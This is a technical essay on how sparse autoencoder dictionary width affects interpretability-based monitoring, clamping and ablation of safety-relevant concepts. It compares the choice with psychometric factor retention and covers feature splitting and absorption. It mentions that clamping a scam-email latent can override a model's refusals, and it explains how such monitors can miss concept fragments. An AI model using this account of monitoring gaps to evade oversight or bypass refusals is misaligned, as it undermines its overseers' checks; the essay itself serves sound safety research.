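# Choosing Dictionary Size for Safety-Relevant Features: What Factor Retention Research Can and Cannot Tell Us

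## What does dictionary size decide, and why compare it with counting factors?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It expresses that activity as a sum of a few units, often called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something a person can recognise, such as a city, a bug in a program or an attempt to deceive. The number of latents in the dictionary is its width, and researchers have to choose it before training.

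Psychologists have faced a similar choice for decades. Factor analysis explains the correlations among test scores or questionnaire answers with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors, and the analyst must decide how many to keep. Psychometricians have developed retention rules for that decision, simulated what goes wrong with too many or too few factors, and debated how to separate a general factor from specific ones. SAE researchers face similar problems. In a wider dictionary, one concept may split into several narrower latents (feature splitting), or a general latent may fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead (feature absorption). Nobody seems to have published an SAE after using a psychometric rule to choose its width, so whether factor retention research can help is an open question. The answer depends first on how similar factor models and SAEs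 are.

### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it has one vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each vector has 2,304 numbers. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents for those vectors, or between 7 and 228 latents per dimension.

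Two hypotheses justify such a lopsided ratio. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature (a property that the model itself represents) is a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others.

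Overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Each feature is either absent or positive and is represented by an arrow of length one, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength *t*, a reading along its own arrow gives *t* and a reading along each of the others gives −*t*/2. Setting negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. But if all three features are present with equal strength, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

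SAEs are built on the assumption that features are directions, which may not hold for everything a model represents. Shi and colleagues also describe representations of days and months that lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, though researchers dispute whether those circles are features themselves or correlated one-dimensional features squeezed together.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list *z* with one number for each latent, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of *x*:

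*z* = σ(E*x* + *b*)

*x̂* = D*z* + *c*

Here E and D are matrices, *b* and *c* are constant vectors, and σ is a function that sets many entries of *z* to zero and leaves no entry negative. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent. The reconstruction *x̂* is therefore a weighted sum of the directions of the latents that fire, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make a loss small, averaged over a great many tokens. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large open collection of SAEs, used

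loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and ‖*z*‖₀ is the number of latents with a nonzero value on that token. The average of that number over tokens is L0.

Width, the sparsity penalty λ and L0 are easy to confuse. Width is the number of entries in *z*, and so the number of directions in the dictionary. The penalty λ sets a threshold: an additional active latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. L0 is the number of active latents, so it tends to fall as λ rises. Lieberum and colleagues varied λ at a fixed width to get dictionaries with different L0. Other designs set L0 more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest values on each token, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, penalised the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target. With any of these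 methods, a dictionary of a million latents can have the same L0 as one of 16,000.

In practice, people choose the width mostly by budget and by feel. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. They looked for the mix of width and training steps that gave the lowest loss for a given compute budget. On the download page for *gemma scope 2 4b it*, one of the newer open suites, Google offers widths from 16,000 to a million and, as a separate choice, small, medium or large L0. Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents with medium L0, and sends readers to an online browser of latents to get a qualitative sense of the rest. Neither procedure starts from a concept that someone needs to find.

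The dictionary that training produces can also be smaller than its nominal width. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their narrowest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest, which left the 34-million dictionary with roughly 12 million live latents. The number of live latents is also not a count of discovered features. Lieberum and colleagues warned that many of the 30 million latents in their collection probably overlap.

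Still, larger dictionaries do have latents for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each word occurs in a stand-in for the training text. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. If that pattern continued, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents to get its own. Information about a concept can be present without a dedicated latent, because several broader latents can identify the concept jointly. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "New York state" can together identify New York City, but this helps little if the goal is to switch the concept off.

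### The common factor model

Suppose that 400 students sit ten exams. After standardising the scores, so that each exam has mean zero and variance one, an analyst can write each student's results as a vector *x* of ten numbers and model it as

*x* = Λ*f* + ε

The vector *f* holds the student's standing on a few unobserved factors, perhaps verbal and mathematical ability. Λ is a table of loadings, with a row for each exam and a column for each factor. Each loading gives the strength of the link between an exam and a factor. The last term, ε, holds what is specific to each exam, including measurement error. The model assumes that these specific parts are uncorrelated with one another, so any correlation between two exams must come from the factors. If history has a loading of 0.8 on verbal ability and literature has 0.7, neither has a loading on mathematical ability, and the two factors are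 uncorrelated, then the model predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between history and literature.

Analysts usually judge how many factors the data can support by looking at eigenvalues. The ten-by-ten table of correlations has ten eigenvalues, which add up to ten. Each measures how much of the variation among students lies along one of ten perpendicular directions. A direction with an eigenvalue of 4 carries as much variance as four exams, or 40% of the total. Many retention rules rank the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and set a cutoff between factors and noise.

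The number of factors does not determine what the factors are. An analyst can turn the verbal and mathematical axes by 45 degrees, so that one new axis measures overall ability and the other measures whether a student is stronger with words or numbers. The loadings change to match, the product Λ*f* stays the same, and the model fits the exam scores equally well. The data therefore determine the plane in which the two factors lie, but the analyst chooses the axes within it. Psychologists call turning the axes rotation, and usually pick the rotation that gives each exam large loadings on few factors and small ones on the rest.

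The SAE equation resembles the factor model equation, though the differences matter as much as the similarities. The decoder D corresponds to the loadings Λ, the latent values *z* to the factor scores *f*, and the reconstruction error to ε. In both models, someone has to choose how many columns the matrix has.

| | Common factor model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | Fewer factors than observed variables | More latents than activation dimensions |
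| Scores | Dense: everyone has a value on every factor, positive or negative | Sparse and non-negative: most latents are at zero on any token |
| Usual sample | Hundreds of respondents | Hundreds of millions of tokens, or billions |
| Freedom in the solution | Any rotation of the factors fits equally well | Sparsity rules out most rotations, but does not guarantee a unique answer |
| Target of the fit | Correlations among variables | Each individual activation |
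| What is left over | Noise, unrelated from one variable to the next | Anything the dictionary did not reconstruct |

The first row shows the biggest obstacle to borrowing a factor-retention rule. Shi and colleagues point out that conventional factor analysis returns no more directions than there are dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, that limit is 2,304, far below the size of even a 16,384-latent dictionary. Sample sizes also differ greatly. With 400 respondents, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.05. Shi and colleagues list two recent protocols that train a single dictionary on 500 million tokens, and Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion. With 500 million independent observations, chance would move a correlation by about 0.00004. Tokens from the same document are far from independent, but a rule designed to guard against sampling noise is still much less necessary here.

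Sparsity helps select an SAE's axes, much as rotation criteria do in psychology. If one latent has the value 1 on a token and another has 0, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives both a value of about 0.7, so the token needs two active latents instead of one. On other tokens, the rotation makes one of the values negative, which the SAE does not allow. The loss is therefore lower for some axes than for others, but this only partly fixes the axes, because latents can still vary between training runs. The SAE's reconstruction error, which takes the place of ε, also differs from it in having a good deal of structure. In work that Shi and colleagues review, Engels and colleagues (2025) used linear regression to predict the reconstruction error of open SAEs from the activation, with an average *R*² across coordinates of 0.15 to 0.72 depending on the dictionary.

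### When one missed fragment is enough to fail

Whether a width is good depends on how the dictionary will be used. For browsing, a dictionary that shows many recognisable things is good enough. A dictionary used for interventions that have to catch a concept wherever it occurs must meet a much stricter standard. Monitoring means watching whether certain latents fire. Clamping means holding a latent at a chosen value while the model runs. Ablation means clamping a latent to zero and checking what changes in the model's output.

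Templeton and colleagues found latents that are clearly relevant to safety, including ones for biological weapons, backdoors in code, secrecy and scam emails. Clamping the scam email latent to a high value could make the model write a scam email that its training would normally make it refuse to write. Their ablations on more harmless text show that an output can depend on more than one latent. The model continued a sentence about John wanting to be alone by calling him sad, and the two latents whose removal most affected that word were one for wanting solitude and one for sadness.

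Amplifying a concept is much easier than suppressing it. Turning up a single latent is enough to push the model towards scam emails, even if ten others also carry part of the concept. To suppress the concept, an intervention has to reach all of them. A fragment is any latent that carries part of a concept, whether or not its label names the concept. If the intervention misses one fragment, the model can still use the concept, and a successful clamping experiment doesn't show whether any fragments were missed. Templeton and colleagues had not established that their latent for errors in code covered all kinds of error, and they suspected that many other latents represented different kinds.

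Two measures define the standard exactly. Coverage is the share of a concept's true occurrences on which at least one selected latent fires. Precision is the share of tokens where the concept is present, out of all tokens on which at least one selected latent fires. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of decision-making agents, defines the recall of a group of latents the same way as coverage here. A latent fires when its value is above zero, which is also the convention in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial features.

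An invented example shows how the two differ. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, 100 refer to explosives. Latent A fires on explosives in general, B on blasting in mines, and C on mentions of fertiliser, a few of which concern ammonium nitrate as an explosive and many more gardening.

| Selected latents | Occurrences caught (of 100) | False alarms | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
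| A | 70 | 5 | 70% | 93% | 0.80 |
| A and B | 90 | 7 | 90% | 93% | 0.91 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

F1, the harmonic mean of the two measures, is a common way to combine them, and it is highest when A and B are selected. That selection misses ten tokens, so it fails for an intervention that must catch everything. Those ten tokens activate a latent labelled "fertiliser", which nobody searching for explosives would think to select, and ablating it does a lot of collateral damage. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) has an even smaller example, in which the main latent fires on seven of ten cases and other latents cover the remaining three.

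Coverage also depends on what counts as an occurrence. A monitor that scans a whole document may need to detect the concept only once, whereas an ablation has to work on every token where the concept influences the output. The same latents can therefore be adequate for monitoring but useless for ablation.

### Why reconstruction error does not measure coverage

A low loss does not guarantee good coverage, partly because the loss is an average over tokens. In the explosives example, suppose the concept accounts for a tenth of an activation's squared length wherever it occurs, and all activations are about equally long. Missing the concept completely on 10 tokens out of 10,000 then adds only 0.01% of the total squared length to the error. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was left unexplained. The existing error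 could therefore be thousands of times larger than the error from missing the concept.

Coverage can also fail without any reconstruction error, which is more troubling. If latent B's direction already contains the general "explosives" direction, the SAE can rebuild the activation perfectly from B while A stays at zero. An intervention on A then does nothing.

Squared error also weights directions by how much they vary, which can be a poor guide to what they do, so extra width can go to features that don't matter for any safety application. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the output and the model's later activations used two latents for the cluster.

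An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss almost all of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. When all features fired equally often, two popular designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. The failure is not inevitable, since a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions with equally frequent features. On a real model, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, although the model could list every borough when asked.

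### Probes

Measuring coverage takes labelled examples of the concept, which are harder to get than examples of a latent firing. Templeton and colleagues checked precision for a handful of latents by having another model score about a thousand activations of each against the latent's description. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably a latent fires on text that fits its description, because such text is hard to produce without bias and because a latent may represent something narrower than its description. Negative examples also need to be chosen carefully. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with politicians in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A detector of people in general looks like a detector of politicians if the negatives are random words, and so does a detector of anything political if the negatives are only non-political people.

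When labels are available, the standard tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and predicts that the concept is present when the sum is high enough. A *k*-sparse probe can use only *k* units. Gurnee and colleagues applied such probes to neurons, the network's own units, and SAE researchers apply them to latents. If one latent carries the whole concept, *k* = 1 is enough. If accuracy keeps climbing as *k* grows, the concept is probably split across several units. High precision with low recall suggests that a unit is narrower than the concept, such as one for French nouns when the concept is French.

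A linear probe, which can use the whole activation, provides a baseline for judging the latents. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, trained SAEs on models that predict chess moves. For each property of the board, they selected the latents with a precision of at least 0.95 and predicted the property whenever any of them fired. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 and linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98, so the activations contained information about the board that the selected latents missed. Even the probes did poorly on some concepts of chess strategy. The model may not represent those concepts clearly, in which case no dictionary size would help.

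A probe can miss a feature that the model represents. Shi and colleagues analyze a case in which two features lie at opposite ends of a single dimension. No linear readout explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are, but a readout that cuts off negative values becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer. A probe can also detect a feature that the model doesn't use, so researchers also run ablations. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated a neuron that detects French text, the loss rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

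## What happens to a concept's latents as the dictionary gets wider?

A wider dictionary can spread a concept across several latents, through feature splitting or feature absorption. The latents usually have labels that mention the concept after splitting, but often don't after absorption, so a person who selects latents by label will miss those latents.

### Splitting

The standard example of splitting comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., Anthropic, 2023). In a small dictionary for a one-layer language model, one latent fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as text with letters, digits and two other characters. A larger dictionary for the same model, with 4,096 latents, had three base64 latents: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 text that encodes ordinary characters.

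The main base64 latent in the larger dictionary does not fire on single digits, so ablating it alone would not affect those tokens. Bricken and colleagues saw a similar gap in a latent for Hebrew. They suspected it arose partly because another latent fires on the first byte of most Hebrew characters. In another of their dictionaries, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", in different contexts.

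Looking for splits by eye is slow. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used *k*-sparse probes to test for them. They studied a concept with an unambiguous answer, the first letter of a token, in Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the latents with a penalty on its weights, picked the *k* latents with the largest weights, and trained an ordinary probe on those *k* alone. They count a split if going from *k* to *k* + 1 latents raises F1 by more than 0.03.

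For the letter L, for example, adding a second latent in one of the 16,000-latent dictionaries raised F1 by about 0.08, and each latent after that added less than 0.01. One of the two fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". For the letter N, F1 hardly changed as *k* grew, so one latent was enough. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 separates these two cases, so the exact choice matters little here. Chanin and colleagues regard this kind of splitting as mostly harmless because both halves are easy to identify. That seems right for coverage, as long as the person selecting latents picks both.

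The test does not count small fragments. Suppose the selected latents never fire by mistake and catch 90% of a concept's occurrences. Their F1 is then 2 × 0.9 / 1.9, or about 0.947. Raising F1 by 0.03 requires about 95.6% coverage, so the next latent has to catch at least another 5.6% of all occurrences by itself. If ten other latents catch the remaining occurrences, 1% each, the test finds no further split, and an intervention on the selected latents still misses one occurrence in ten.

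A split need not match any distinction that the model makes. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. Makelov and colleagues also found at least ten latents in a dictionary for GPT-2 small that split a single two-valued attribute among them, the position of a name in a sentence. These latents fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no apparent meaning, so someone selecting latents by label would have no reason to group them.

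Whether splitting continues as the dictionary grows may depend on the sparsity penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests this on a network with 64 hidden neurons and a task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features, using dictionaries from half to 16 times as wide as the hidden layer. With an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the latent values) of 0.1 or more, the estimated number of features levelled off. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing at every width tested. In the language model Gemma, however, Chanin and colleagues found that dictionaries with lower L0 split letters more often, which suggests that a stronger penalty can increase splitting. The two studies count different things, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to recommend a strong penalty as a way to prevent splitting.

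### New latents and recombined ones

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different widths to test whether a wider one only splits the latents of a narrower one into more detailed latents. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304 latents and keeping the sparsity penalty the same. L0 was 35 in the narrowest dictionary and between 39 and 44 in the others, while the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

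Leask and colleagues' method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary's error falls when it receives a latent, the latent carries information that the dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary now represents the same thing twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent, and it should replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Testing every combination would take far too long, so they use cosine similarity as a shortcut, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, they set the threshold at 0.4.

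The 1,536-latent dictionary had 657 latents whose similarity to every latent in the 768-latent dictionary was below the threshold. Adding them to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have similarities of only about 0.3, and the smaller dictionary's error is 3.29 where this latent fires, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. Retraining alone does not produce this many new latents. When Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of the same width from different random starting points, 94% of the latents had a counterpart above the threshold.

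The reconstruction latents are more awkward to use for interventions. Some are ordinary splits, but others resemble several latents of the smaller dictionary at once, which suggests that the larger dictionary has combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents coloured shapes in three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and of length one, the L1 penalty for a blue square falls from 2 to √2 (about 1.41), which is the length of the two directions added together.

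The larger dictionary contains no new information, but "blue" now takes three latents instead of one. With ten colours and ten shapes, the same change would take the dictionary from 20 latents to 100, and "blue" from one latent to ten. Colour and shape are independent here, so a concept can split even when it has no natural subtypes. Someone who wants to suppress blue has to find the latent for every blue shape, and the labels on those latents may mention only the shapes.

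To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width.

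If those decompositions are right, the Einstein latent is a fragment of "German", and an intervention that must remove every trace of that concept should include it. The evidence is indirect. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, and Shi and colleagues note that it reconstructs weights without testing what the latents do when the model runs. They also note that similarity varies continuously, with no clear gap at which to set a threshold between novel and reconstruction latents.

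Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths and picking the one that suits the task. Their tests on GPT-2 show why it is hard to recommend one width for every task. When a probe could use only one latent, the relation between width and accuracy differed between datasets. They also tested concept removal, where ablating up to 50 latents should damage the probe for one concept without affecting the probes for others. Scores on this test generally fell as the dictionaries got wider, though not at every step.

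### Absorption in a four-feature model

One concept is often a special case of another. Every labrador is a dog, and the word "short" always starts with S. The general feature is the parent and the specific one is the child, which is active only when the parent is. Chanin and colleagues show what an SAE does with such a pair in a model small enough to check completely. The model has four features, whose directions are perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space, and each has strength 1 when active. Feature 0 is active 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time. The SAE has exactly four latents, enough to represent each feature with its own latent.

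When the features were independent, training recovered each one perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then allowed feature 1 to be active only when feature 0 was, and changed nothing else. Feature 1 was still active 5% of the time overall. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction but no longer fired when feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 had a decoder direction that now combined both features, so it could reconstruct those activations by itself. Features 2 and 3 were still independent, and training still recovered them perfectly.

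The sparsity penalty explains the change. Call the parent's direction *p* and the child's *c*, and keep every decoder direction at length one, so that training cannot reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the latent values smaller. There are two ways to rebuild the activations perfectly:

- With separate latents, the parent latent has the value 1 on 25% of tokens and the child latent has the value 1 on 5%. The expected L1 cost is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.
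- With absorption, the parent latent has the value 1 only on the 20% of tokens where the parent occurs without the child. On the other 5%, the activation is *p* + *c*, which has length √2. The child latent points in that direction and has the value √2. The expected cost is 0.20 + 0.05√2 ≈ 0.271.

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by about 10% and leaves reconstruction unchanged. Of every 100 tokens, 25 contain the parent concept, and the parent latent fails to fire on 5 of those, so its coverage drops from 100% to 80%. Its precision is still perfect, and its strongest examples look correct.

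When more child latents absorb a parent feature's direction, the parent latent fails to fire on more of the tokens where the parent is present. Suppose the parent always occurs with exactly one of five children, each active on 5% of tokens. Each child that absorbs the parent's direction lowers the average sparsity penalty by 0.05 × (2 − √2), or about 0.029.

| Children that have absorbed the parent | Expected L1 cost | Coverage of the parent latent |
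|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.471 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.441 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.412 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.383 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.354 | 0% |

In the last row the parent latent never fires, so its place in the dictionary is free for something else. This is complete splitting, with five specific latents and no general one. The reconstruction is perfect in every row.

In this example, an L1 penalty keeps falling as absorption increases, so it doesn't stop training halfway. Chanin and colleagues prove this with a family of SAEs indexed by a number δ between 0 (separate latents) and 1 (full absorption). On tokens with both features, the parent latent has the value 1 − δ, and the child latent's direction includes δ times the parent's. Their proof lets decoder directions grow longer, which makes the L1 penalty on those tokens 2 − δ. If the directions have to keep length one, the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1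 + δ²), which also falls throughout, from 2 to √2. An L0 penalty falls only when δ reaches 1, where the parent latent switches off on those tokens and the average number of active latents drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

Real features vary in strength, and real hierarchies have exceptions in which the child feature occurs without its parent. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent latent still fired together with the child latent, but at 0.22 instead of 1, which they call partial absorption. Once the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the parent latent switched off completely. In another run, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent's value was 0.67 on tokens where both features occurred. A TopK variant with no L1 penalty also showed clear absorption, since an SAE with a fixed number of active latents can use the freed latent to reduce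 its error elsewhere.

Coverage can miss partial absorption. A latent with a value of 0.22 counts as firing, so coverage stays at 100%, but ablating that latent removes only about a fifth of the parent's direction. The child latent still supplies the rest. For ablations, it helps to measure how much of the concept's direction the selected latents carry as well as how often they fire.

### The missing "short"

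In a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents, one latent appears to detect tokens that start with S. It reaches an F1 of 0.81, and most people would accept that description after seeing its strongest examples on a dashboard. But it does not fire on the token "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear probe on the activations classifies it correctly. A different latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fires instead.

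Chanin and colleagues first checked how much of the "starts with S" direction the "short" latent contains. Its cosine similarity with the probe for that direction is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on the token "short" as the main latent does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the direction to the activation. A search for latents that point the same way as the probe could easily miss one with such a low similarity.

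They then asked the model for the word's first letter, ablated one latent at a time, and measured the change in the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, and no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they removed only the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore using the first-letter information in that latent.

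This is strong evidence about one latent in one dictionary. The "short" latent is a real counterpart to the invented "fertiliser" latent because nobody looking for first-letter latents would select it, and ablating it has side effects.

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption across hundreds of dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues defined a rate:

absorption rate = number of absorptions / number of tokens that the probe correctly identifies

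They first use the *k*-sparse test to find all the main latents for a letter, so that an ordinary split, such as one between capital and lower-case L, does not count as absorption. Next they collect the tokens on which the probe is right but no main latent is active. For each of these tokens, or for a random 200 if there are more, they estimate the effect of ablating each latent. They count an absorption if the latent whose ablation hurts the correct answer most has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

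The absorption rate can be much lower than the share of tokens the main latents miss. Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens that start with S, and the main latents do not activate on 200 of them. If 60 of those 200 pass both checks, the absorption rate is 6%, although the main latents miss 20% of the tokens. On the other 140, two latents may share the direction, or the information may be in the reconstruction error.

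The absorption rate is probably too low because it excludes cases where several latents absorb the direction together and, by requiring the main latents to be completely inactive, cases of partial absorption. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so ablations at the original word have little effect. Chanin and colleagues suggest replacing the ablation with a measure of how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. This would work at any layer and could include the missing cases, but it would no longer show that the model uses the latent. Shi and colleagues add that the thresholds are hand-picked and that nobody has estimated the metric's false positive rate, so the absorption rate can't be called a strict lower bound.

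Every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed some absorption, including L1 and TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B and L1 dictionaries for Qwen2 0.5B. In Gemma Scope, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 in the worst dictionaries. It was higher in dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher when L0 was low. Rates varied widely between letters.

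The four-feature model suggests why width has this effect. A narrow dictionary has no latent for the word "short", so the general latent has to fire on it. Once a wider dictionary has a latent for "short", that latent can absorb the general direction, and the general latent then fails to fire on the word. Templeton and colleagues found that wider dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts, and each of these could cause a similar failure in every general concept that includes it. The failures added at larger widths should each affect fewer examples, because the concepts are rarer, but there are many more of them, and a test set is least likely to include the examples they affect.

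Low L0 raises absorption because it strengthens the training incentive to use fewer active latents. Across Gemma Scope, first-letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the opposite at high L0. The best balance was at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though it differed between letters, and no dictionary's best latent matched the linear probe. Changing width and L0 can therefore reduce absorption but not eliminate it. A few newer architectures try to prevent it by changing how the dictionary is trained.

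Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter the model gave as its answer by setting the latent for the true first letter to zero and another letter's latent to its usual value. This worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, and best at an L0 of 75 to 150. Even in the dictionaries where it worked well on average, the edit succeeded completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce that pattern, but Chanin and colleagues did not check whether the tokens where the edit failed were the absorbed ones.

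The published rates for first letters are a poor guide to how much of a safety-relevant concept like deception would be absorbed, although the same pressure causes absorption in both. A first letter has thousands of children, one for each common word that starts with it, and the hierarchy has no exceptions. Deception probably has fewer sharply defined subtypes and less clear boundaries, which would favour partial absorption.

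Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" in an almost opposite sense, for specific latents that collapse into one general latent. In their model, *k* children are active at once, and each adds its own component of length α to a shared parent direction. Under an L0 penalty λ, one general latent gives a lower loss than *k* specific ones when λ is at least α²*k*/(*k* − 1). That kind of absorption would lose the difference between apples and pears but still cover "fruit". From here on, "absorption" has the meaning Chanin and colleagues gave it.

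### Why a parent and its child cannot both keep their own latents

The proof by Chanin and colleagues follows one path from separate latents to absorbed ones. As Shi and colleagues point out, that does not establish what the best dictionary looks like. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) instead derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty, unit-length decoder directions and an encoder that always finds the best latent values.

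One condition applies to pairs of latents A and B whose directions have cosine similarity cos θ. On at least one token where A is off, B must reach at least (1 − cos θ) times its average over all tokens. Both latents must also be off on some tokens, which is easy to satisfy when latents are sparse.

A parent and its child fail this test. Let A be the parent latent and B the child latent from the example above, with perpendicular directions. To pass, the child latent would have to reach its average value, 0.05, on some token where the parent latent is off, because cos θ is 0. But the child never occurs without the parent, so the child latent is zero on all those tokens. The pair still fails at any other angle unless cos θ is exactly 1, in which case the two latents have the same direction.

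After absorption, the pair passes easily. The child latent now points along *p* + *c*, so its cosine similarity with the parent latent is about 0.71, and its average value is 0.071. While the parent latent is off, the child latent needs to reach 0.29 × 0.071, or about 0.02, and it reaches 1.41. With the roles reversed, the parent latent needs to reach about 0.06 while the child latent is off, and it reaches 1.

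The reason is the same trade as before, starting with a small step. If the parent latent is always on when the child latent is, training can lower the parent latent's value slightly on those tokens and tilt the child latent's direction slightly towards the parent's. This lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A child latent that sometimes fires without the parent hinders this trade, because on those tokens the tilt adds some of the parent's direction where it does not belong. The parent latent would need a negative value to cancel it, which the SAE does not allow.

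On Dorrell's account, splitting and absorption solve the same problem by replacing nested latents with mutually exclusive ones, which satisfy the condition under much broader circumstances. Splitting replaces "dog" with a latent for each breed, while absorption keeps a latent that looks like "dog" but fires only on dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. Absorption is therefore a form of splitting with a leftover category, and the table of five children shows how one turns into the other as that category shrinks. A wider dictionary doesn't protect against either, because the condition applies to an optimal dictionary of any size, and Dorrell shows that with unlimited width an optimal dictionary can have a latent for every datapoint.

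The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and a single token with the child latent on and the parent latent off can be enough to meet it. In the run by Chanin and colleagues where 5% of the child's occurrences lacked the parent, separate latents with perpendicular directions would meet the condition, yet the trained SAE still showed partial absorption. Meeting the condition therefore rules out a strict hierarchy between two latents, but it does not show that either of them covers its concept.

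### Text unlike the training text

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 65,000 tokens from the web text it had trained on. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of the tokens, which gives 14 million ordered pairs. None of these pairs violated the condition, nor did any of the 77 million pairs obtained by lowering the cutoff to 0.2%. The dictionary therefore behaved as the theory predicts, with no strictly nested pair among the latents tested.

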